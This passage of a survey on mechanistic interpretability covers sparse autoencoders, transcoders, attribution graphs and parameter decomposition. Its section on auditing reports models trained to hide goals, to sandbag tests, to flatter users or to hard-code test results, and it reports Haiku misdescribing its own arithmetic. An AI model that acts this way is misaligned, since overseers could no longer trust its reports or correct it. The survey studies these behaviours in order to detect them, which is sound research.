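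Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting still outperforms steering. They think prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train these models to follow prompts, while steering is a form of "controlled damage". They value steering mainly as a causal test of whether a latent's label is right. Their results suggest that AxBench's judge can also miss successes. When they steered with a "Spain" latent, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept.

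Researchers have not yet settled how to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking those with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach, and that latents whose directions are similar to a probe's often steer comparably well. One would expect this if SAEs split a concept among several latents.

### Known and unknown concepts

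In a position paper on using SAEs "to discover unknowns", Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of the losses but offer a different defence. They observe that in every one of these tasks the researcher names the concept at the start, such as basketball players for a detector to find or the Golden Gate Bridge for a steered model to write about. In other work, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For instance, someone may want to know what makes people click on headlines without having a hypothesis in mind.

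Peng and colleagues argue that we should expect SAEs to lose to simpler methods when the concept is known. A detector that uses an SAE's reconstruction has less information than one that uses the original activation, and prompting benefits from the model's training. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept nobody has thought of. An SAE provides a list of candidates, which they can narrow to those that predict clicks or are active during a particular computation.

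Unreliable latents also do less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Suppose an SAE latent leads a researcher to hypothesize that headlines about protests attract more clicks, but the latent misses a third of such headlines. The researcher can still test the hypothesis by labeling all the headlines without the latent. A monitor that relied on the same latent would miss a third of the headlines it was meant to catch.

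The distinction fits Google DeepMind's experience, in which the SAE did worse as a detector but revealed the question marks in the data. But Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that ordinary probes could also find unexpected problems in data. Marks also reports that semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where auditors searched for a model's hidden objective. SAEs should therefore be tested against strong baselines for discovery as much as for detection. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison in which hypotheses from an SAE beat those from topic models and from prompting a language model.

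They also acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts. Much of AI safety does, since people already know they want to detect deception and harmful intent. Marks thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are looking for but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks a person believes. A probe trained on data where the two answers always match can't learn the difference, but someone reading latents might find a separate one for each. Nanda's team doubted that this problem would arise often if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

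SAEs could be excellent for discovery without achieving the original goal of a complete inventory of a model's features, because a search for hypotheses succeeds even if only a few latents are useful.

### What a loss to a probe can show

These results are consistent with features being directions. A linear probe measures an activation along one direction, and difference in means and ReFT-r1 each find one direction per concept. When a linear probe detects harmful intent almost perfectly, even behind unfamiliar jailbreaks, it shows that the information is linearly accessible, which supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but not the strong one.

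SAEs' losses to simpler methods count instead against the further assumption that training for sparse reconstruction will pick out the directions people need. A direction can exist in the activations but be missing from the SAE's dictionary or spread over many latents. Even if a probe can detect harmful intent, that concept may not be one of the model's own units. The probe may be combining dozens of smaller concepts, in which case the SAE could describe the model correctly and still be worse at detecting harmful intent.

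A probe's advantage can also disappear when features occur in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines this problem in models that store more features than they have dimensions. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, for example, two active features can make the inactive one between them look active, so a linear probe could report a feature that isn't there. This error might not show up in training if the two active features never occurred together there. No linear rule can avoid all such errors once different sets of features produce the same activation.

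In the paper's experiments, SAEs also failed to recover the features in this situation, but sparse coding succeeded. Sparse coding runs a new search for each activation to find a sparse combination of directions, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates the combination in one step. If that result carries over to language models, the encoder is part of the problem, and researchers could fix it without giving up directions or sparsity.

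The comparisons do support the charge that the field committed itself to SAEs too early. Researchers could have made similar ones soon after the first SAE results on language models, since logistic regression and averaging were old techniques by 2023 and AxBench's training examples cost almost nothing. Yet in February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found relatively few studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, and the baselines in those studies varied in quality. They knew of only two studies that reported failures. For more than a year, researchers had known little about whether their most popular tool outperformed existing methods.

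### From one tool to a whole field

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott drew a much broader conclusion. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than by following each molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also call the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent" and recommend scaling back investment.

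The AI Frontiers essay's evidence about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is Google DeepMind's decision to give them lower priority and its harmful-intent result. The newsletter version of the essay wrongly says the company gave lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, when the team in fact moved its effort from SAEs to other kinds of interpretability. The version on the AI Frontiers website describes the decision correctly.

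The rest of their evidence is a list of earlier disappointments. Some saliency maps barely change when researchers randomize parts of the network, which is a serious flaw, but saliency maps are a different method from circuit analysis. A study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla is better evidence because it concerns circuits in a large model. In that study, months of work produced an explanation that held only partly when the format of the task changed. Still, a list of failures alone can't establish that the returns are close to zero.

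Their argument about compression is strongest against explaining a whole model and weaker against explaining one behaviour, which doesn't require reducing the entire model to a paragraph. They add that a compressed description loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Google DeepMind's probe results support this point, since what the SAE left out mattered much more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

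Marks defends SAEs, but another of his arguments partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. He does not count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. When such a probe outperforms SAEs, he thinks people should expect less of interpretability in general, not only of SAEs, because the result shows that the task didn't require understanding the model. But this argument applies only to tasks where someone has already named the target and collected good examples.

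As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons without trying to trace circuits. AxBench offers mixed support for this. Linear artificial tomography, from the original representation engineering paper, was barely better than SAEs at detection and worse at steering. Difference in means and ReFT-r1, which also work on whole activations, did better than SAEs at both. All three methods look for a direction that represents a concept, so a field that followed this advice would give up dictionaries and circuits but keep the idea that features are directions.

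## What work inside the framing has found

The comparisons with probes and prompts tested SAEs as detectors and steering tools, but Olah and colleagues had wanted features as the parts from which to work out circuits. In March 2025, the month Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority, Anthropic published two papers that traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings.

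### Imitating a layer

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process the information at each position in the text. An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model, but not how the MLP changes it. Researchers can train one SAE before an MLP and another after it, but a latent in the first affects a latent in the second through thousands of neurons, and the effect depends on which other latents are active.

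A transcoder takes the MLP's place. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the output as a sum of a few directions, so latents in different layers connect through ordinary weights. Ameisen and colleagues use the cross-layer version, whose latents can also contribute to later layers:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the activation that layer ℓ reads, a_ℓ lists the values of that layer's latents, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D are the encoder and decoders. As with an SAE, training penalizes both errors and latent activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

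The team also trained a transcoder with 10 million latents on a smaller, 18-layer model. When they used it in place of all the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

### From a prompt to a graph

A stand-in that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain the model, so the team repairs the stand-in separately for each prompt. They measure how far the transcoder's output is from the original model's at each layer and token, then add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The repaired stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

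With attention fixed, one latent influences another by its value times the weight between them. For example, if a "Texas" latent has a value of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" latent is 1.5, it contributes 3. If a "say a capital" latent contributes 1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.5, and "Texas" supplies two-thirds of it.

An attribution graph maps all these influences, from the words of the prompt to the predicted next token. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes those with little influence on the output. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group related ones by hand.

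Because the graph describes the stand-in, the last step is to test it on the original model. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with a second, direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

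### Planning a rhyme

The team also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They expected the model to write most of the line before choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Latents for the sound of "it" were active there, and they promoted latents for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" latents also promoted latents for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line.

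Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model instead used a transition that suited "habit". Suppressing both endings and activating a latent for "green" changed the prediction only when done at the line break. The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

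They found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack latents for some words. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that resemble Haiku's. Outside researchers can also build attribution graphs using a library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*.

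Another discovery was that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When the team asked how it had got the answer, Haiku instead described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. One latent on the last-digit path responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The team had not been looking for addition in academic citations, but noticed that this latent also fired there, just before the year of publication. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, the model was adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. Replacing the latent with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

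### The other three-quarters

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and warn that these are a biased sample. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures arise because the method copies the model's attention patterns, so the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to a latent that was active after "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right date. The method also can't explain how a model continues "Aunt" with "Sally" after seeing the name earlier in the text. Older work on induction heads had already explained that behaviour, and Ameisen and colleagues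 concede that their graph could be seen as a step backwards.

Error terms cause other failures. When someone asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused. The team couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term.

Graphs also omit inactive latents, even when the model's answer depends on their being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. The team found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. A graph for the Jordan question alone would have left these latents out.

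Transcoders also show feature splitting, as SAEs do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific latents, which the team had to group by hand.

The interventions are weaker evidence than they may seem because the researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their procedure also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other latents, so Lindsey and colleagues relied most on changes in the model's output. Across pairs of latents, the influence shown in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first latent changed the second. When the team made the same change to the stand-in and the original model, the results were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged badly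 over many layers.

### Does modelling computation answer the criticism?

Potts grants that transcoders, unlike SAEs, approximate a computation and not just a representation. But he thinks both methods depend on the same central assumption, that a sparse stand-in can be faithful enough to explain the original model.

Some of the results in Ameisen and colleagues' paper support him. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still compute its outputs differently from the model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with single-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to latents in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model does reinforce "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the graph omits this. Larger transcoders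 also predicted the effects of interventions slightly less well, although they reconstructed the MLPs' outputs better.

The Apollo researchers' main complaint about SAEs was that they describe activations without regard to what the model computes from them. A transcoder predicts the result of a computation, and experiments can contradict the claims in an attribution graph. The rhyme graph contradicted the team's own expectations. This partly answers the complaint, but basic transcoders fail on the case of colours and shapes, just as SAEs do.

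The findings may also owe less to the dictionary than to the tracing. Ameisen and colleagues say researchers could follow the same steps with ordinary neurons and still learn something useful. The dictionaries did help: in their tests of reconstruction and interpretability, cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer ones, and both did much better than neurons. But the most convincing evidence for the rhyme circuit came from intervening on the original model, and Potts recommends causal tests of that kind.

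### Looking for hidden goals

In rhyming and arithmetic, the researchers chose the behaviour and used the graph to find the mechanism. Audits are a harder test, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. They then asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is the exercise in which Marks found semantic search a good alternative to SAEs.

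Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the goal worked. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing a fictional study. One latent, which fired almost only on text about that study or its biases, was active in all 100 short chats they tried. It was active in only one when they kept the same questions but removed the chat format. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with an extra rhyme about the task. The model added these rhymes even though Marks and colleagues had never trained it to. Suppressing the bias latents cut the probability of an extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

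This is good evidence that dictionaries can reveal how a hidden goal affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can find one, because the team already knew the goal.

Other audits have been less favourable to SAEs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. After learning the answers, the researchers tried public SAEs on two of the models and remained "largely divided" over how much the SAEs would have helped.

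AuditBench made the comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many text fragments for the investigated model to continue outside the chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

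An SAE did help in one case. On a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in eight with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance led it to ask about policy. With either of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. There the SAE produced a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of such clues.

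Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30. They then asked another AI, with or without interpretability tools, to predict whether edits like this would change a behaviour.

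SAEs didn't improve the predictions, and neither did two newer tools that describe activations in words. This held for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a claim that one caused the other. In descriptions from one of the newer tools, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. The connections in an attribution graph represent roughly this kind of causal claim, but the study didn't test graphs, so it doesn't show whether circuits would have helped.

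Researchers who had helped build the newer tools ran this test, so by 2026 developers were publishing negative results about their own tools while the tools were still new.

### Current use at Anthropic

Anthropic still uses both SAEs and transcoders, though Potts had the impression that it left SAEs behind for transcoders in March 2025. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, lists SAE latents and attribution graphs among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic used interpretability in assessing the model's alignment and welfare, but relied on capability tests, outside experts and a staff survey to decide which safety standard the model required. It didn't claim to have certified the model by inspecting its features.

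Anthropic studied a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a similar way. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and selected latents by their estimated effect on the output. The labels for these latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

In June 2026 Anthropic described its usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important latents in it, and use those latents to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. The important latents are hard to find because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them for syntax or particular words.

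One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. When a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, an ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic. The averaged SAE's top latent was for wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge found that the averaged latents described a turn more completely 77% of the time. But they picked out the right turn from ten with only 74% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary latents, because ordinary latents often record the turn's exact words.

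Anthropic has also developed a tool that does not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model gets a higher reward when the second makes a smaller error. Like an SAE, the pair learns by reconstructing activations, but it has no fixed list of directions and no sparsity penalty. The researchers cite SAEs' fixed vocabulary and unpredictable gaps in coverage as reasons for the change.

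The tool was one of the two that later failed Karvonen and colleagues' test, but it had been useful during the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In a separate test, AI agents investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Agents with the tool found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other methods, and they did not need its training data.

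It also gave some independent support for the rhyme-planning result. At the line break in the carrot couplet, its description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house."

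Its descriptions are easier to read than a list of latents, but they can be false. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check important findings with other methods, including attribution graphs.

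## Decomposing weights instead of activations

SAEs, transcoders and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn from a model's activations, which are the results of its computations. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights that perform those computations. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and others began developing it at Apollo Research and continued the work at Goodfire. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts, and argues that reading those thoughts doesn't explain the computations that produce them.

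Transcoders are also meant to describe computation, but they approximate a layer with a much wider network, often with different non-linear units. Such a network can compute things the original layer could not, so it may match the layer's output through a different computation. By contrast, the parts in a parameter decomposition add up to the original weights, and any combination of them is a set of weights the original architecture could have had.

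### Splitting a matrix

A weight matrix W turns an activation x into a new vector, Wx. The simplest kind of matrix, called rank-one, consists of just two vectors, u and v. It measures how far x extends along v and outputs that number times u:

(u vᵀ)x = (v·x) u

The part reads along v and writes along u. Any weight matrix is a sum of such parts:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

The sum can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition.

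Suppose the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is split into two parts. Part 1 has v₁ = (1, 0) and u₁ = (1, 1), and part 2 has v₂ = (0, 1) and u₂ = (1, −1). On the input (3, 0), part 1 reads 3 and writes (3, 3). Part 2 reads 0, because the input is perpendicular to v₂, so deleting it leaves the output at (3, 3). On the input (3, 2), part 2 reads 2 and writes (2, −2), so the output is (5, 1), and deleting part 2 would change it to (3, 3).

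The same matrix can also be split into one part that reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 0), and another that reads along (1, −1) and writes along (0, 1). Both parts read 3 from the input (3, 0), so both are needed to compute the output. If most inputs lie along one axis or the other, the original split usually needs only one part per input, while the new split needs two. Parameter decomposition searches for splits that need few parts per input.

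### What counts as a part

In the current version of the method, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs few of them on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, the whole model could count as a single part. The removal rule is the strictest of the four requirements. If two parts write 5 and −5 along the same direction, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the output by 5, so the method counts both as needed.

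To find out which parts an input needs, the researchers train a separate network that gives each part a score g between 0 and 1, called its causal importance. They then run the model with each part multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with a score of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with a score of 0 can take any strength. Training penalizes high scores, but it also penalizes any change in the model's output. A part should therefore score high only if weakening it does damage.

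### From toy models to GPT-2

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version. It estimated each part's importance from gradients, kept a fixed number of the most important parts and trained them to reproduce the model's output. It had no removal rule. Each part was as large as the whole model, so splitting a model with 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would mean storing 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need, and the method found the right mechanisms in toy models only within a narrow range of settings.

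That June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one parts, each confined to a single matrix. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, such a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The paper also added the importance scores and the removal rule, which it tested by choosing r at random. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model the old one had handled, and in two where the old one had failed. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares it to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without making it fall. With such small parts, however, a mechanism spread over several matrices appears as several parts, which researchers have to group afterwards.

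*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended the method to transformers, the type of network behind language models. A word's importance there depends on its context, so Christensen and Smith gave the importance network the other words as input. They first decomposed a two-layer model whose task was to find a marker earlier in a sequence and repeat the token after it. The decomposition used one part in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which had to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. Those parts formed the two-step circuit that researchers expect for this task.

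They then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Of the 96 parts in use, two in the first MLP were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of one athlete's parts in the original GPT-2 made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete, with little effect on the other athlete. The edit did not remove the association from sport to athlete, since the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

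A decomposition fitted to two sentences leaves most of the model unexplained. It also has spare components, which training can use to build a new, smaller circuit instead of revealing the one GPT-2 uses. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by decomposing only a few randomly selected layers at a time, but they acknowledge it is hard to establish the right answer even for small transformers.

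### A language model in 10,000 parts

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a language model except the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is named for its main addition, a search for harmful combinations of removals. Random values of r rarely produce the most harmful combination, so VPD also trains the parts to withstand the combinations this search finds.

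They also changed the penalty on importance, because a rank-one part can combine two unrelated mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs. For a part the model needs at n positions, the new term is proportional to n log₂(1 + n), which grows slightly faster than n. This expression is about 666 for one part needed at 100 positions, but totals about 567 for two parts needed at 50 positions each, so training favours separating the mechanisms. Even so, some parts in the finished decompositions seemed to serve two unrelated computations.

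The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed 28 million of them, in 24 matrices. The team made 38,912 parts available, and the decomposition used about 10,000. Each position in a text needed 205 of these on average, or about 2%. The table shows how well the model predicts text when the parts replace its weights.

| Weights in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
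| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The row for parts with importance above 0 is the fairest test of the explanation, because it leaves out everything the method marks as unneeded. When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the probability the model typically gives the correct token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. Recovering 12% of the training compute is slightly better than the 10% reported for GPT-4 by Gao and colleagues, who replaced the activations of only one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both models used training compute about equally efficiently. A four-layer model may also be much easier to decompose than GPT-4.

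Many parts have an obvious role. One is active on newlines, another on words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another on the openings of scientific papers. To compare them with transcoder latents, the team showed a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once the team ignored importance scores below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders.

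### Why the parts do not multiply

An SAE can split a general latent into specialized ones because its inactive latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction. VPD requires the output to be preserved whether unneeded parts are on or off.

For example, suppose a layer passes every vector in a plane through unchanged, and its inputs have length one and point at 0, 60 or 120 degrees. Two parts, one for each axis, can do this, but inputs at 60 and 120 degrees need both. A specialized decomposition could use three parts, one for each angle, each reading and writing along its own direction. Each part would then reproduce its own input exactly with the other two off.

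For the input (1, 0), the 0-degree part alone writes the correct output, (1, 0). If the 60-degree part is also on, it reads 0.5 and adds (0.25, 0.43), so the output points in the wrong direction. If the 120-degree part is on too, it adds (0.25, −0.43), and the output becomes (1.5, 0), which is too long. Shrinking all three parts by a third would make them add up to the original layer, but then every input would need all three. The two axis parts reproduce the layer with fewer active parts, so training doesn't favor splitting them.

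In 2025 Sharkey thought that requiring the parts to add up to the original weights would probably be enough to prevent splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues, including Sharkey, have since described a decomposition that meets this requirement but is worthless because it amounts to a lookup table of the training data. It has a separate part for each training text, built to give the right output on that text alone, plus a leftover part that makes the sum match the original weights but isn't needed for any text. The removal rule excludes this decomposition because switching on the leftover or another text's part would ruin the output.

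To test this, the team ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available parts. In each run, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, counting those active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, transcoders with roughly 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

The parts themselves vary between training runs, even though their number is stable. The team compared decompositions trained from different random seeds, matching each part to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that parts write along and 0.52 for those they read along. For whole parts, which match only if both directions do, it was 0.28. The decoder directions of ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81. Transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output, as VPD is, scored 0.44 or less, slightly worse than VPD. Bushnaq and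 colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

The disagreement between runs weakens another piece of the evidence against splitting. Only 2.7% of parts in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents in single-layer transcoders. But two runs that share few parts will produce few multiple matches whether or not any parts have split, so the flat count is better evidence.

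### Attention without heads

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku copied the model's attention patterns and so could not explain them. VPD decomposes the attention matrices too. When a model processes a token, each attention head computes a "query" from it and a "key" from each earlier token. The match between them, called the attention score, determines how much the head attends to that earlier token. If the query and key matrices are each a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of one query part and one key part. For example, if the query part reads a value of 3 from the current token, the key part reads 2 from the earlier token, and their write directions have an overlap of 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The overlap also depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

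In the second layer, one such pair accounts for much of the model's attention to the previous token. The model needs both parts on almost every token. When the team ablated the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that normally attend there. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous-token head", but in this model several heads share it.

Another query part responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It pairs with key parts for "it" and "there", which lets the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". This pairing is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

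### Six parts or 150

The team also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with probability 0.586. They looked for a small set of parts that would still predict "her" with everything else switched off, and found six that raised the probability to 0.895. These six parts form two paths. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun.

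This explanation is easy to read but leaves out most of the computation. When the team searched for combinations of the omitted parts that would disrupt the prediction, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The explanation needed 150 parts instead of six for the prediction to withstand such a search. The team explained only the strongest paths among the 150 parts, and these closely match the original six.

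Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the published work on circuits has this problem, because most methods for finding circuits never test the worst combination of removals. How serious it is depends on the question. Six parts are enough to show where the model gets the princess's gender, but not to list everything that affects its choice of pronoun. They also help explain why the model still said "his" when the team ran the princess sentence using only the six parts that predict "his" for a prince. That result suggests that the male pronoun is the model's default.

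Even the larger graph is incomplete. A harmful combination of removals still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443. The graph also shows how strongly the parts influence one another, but not the functions that connect them, so it can't be used by itself to compute the model's output.

### Editing a part by hand

Replacing a part's write vector doesn't change what the part responds to. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write vector with one pointing towards the letter "o", so that the model would write every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

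The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples had fewer side effects, both near emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, LoRA did better than the edit near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The team admits it chose a favourable case, and recommends hand editing mainly where good training examples are scarce or people need to understand the change.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model, combines the two approaches by fine-tuning through selected parts. Performance improved as soon as its author switched to the single part whose label mentioned only German. This one exploratory case is some evidence that the labels are useful.

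### Where VPD is weak

The search for harmful removals is also the toughest test of the removal rule, and VPD does badly on it. The team measured how far the altered model's predictions moved from the original's, with 0 meaning no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts changes the predictions a great deal.

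Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add noise of 0.001 or −0.001 to an output. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 0.1. A search that removed every circuit with negative noise would raise the total to about 5, even though the model wasn't using any of these circuits. To limit this, they make the search apply the same removals to all 128 texts in a batch, so it can't exploit noise in just one. Robustness still collapsed, and they think much more robustness is achievable. They don't know how much is enough, so what counts as a needed part is still not fully defined.

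VPD's advantage over transcoders also depends on how researchers train the transcoders. When the team replaced all four MLPs, VPD raised the loss less than ordinary transcoders did at the same sparsity. But ordinary transcoders learn to imitate each layer separately, while VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD, with one set raising the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

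Those transcoders worked only under their training conditions, in which each one received the original model's activations. When they instead received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, the increase in loss grew to between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD's increase in loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition the team tried. This suggests that VPD is closer to what the layers compute, but not that it gives the most accurate reconstruction.

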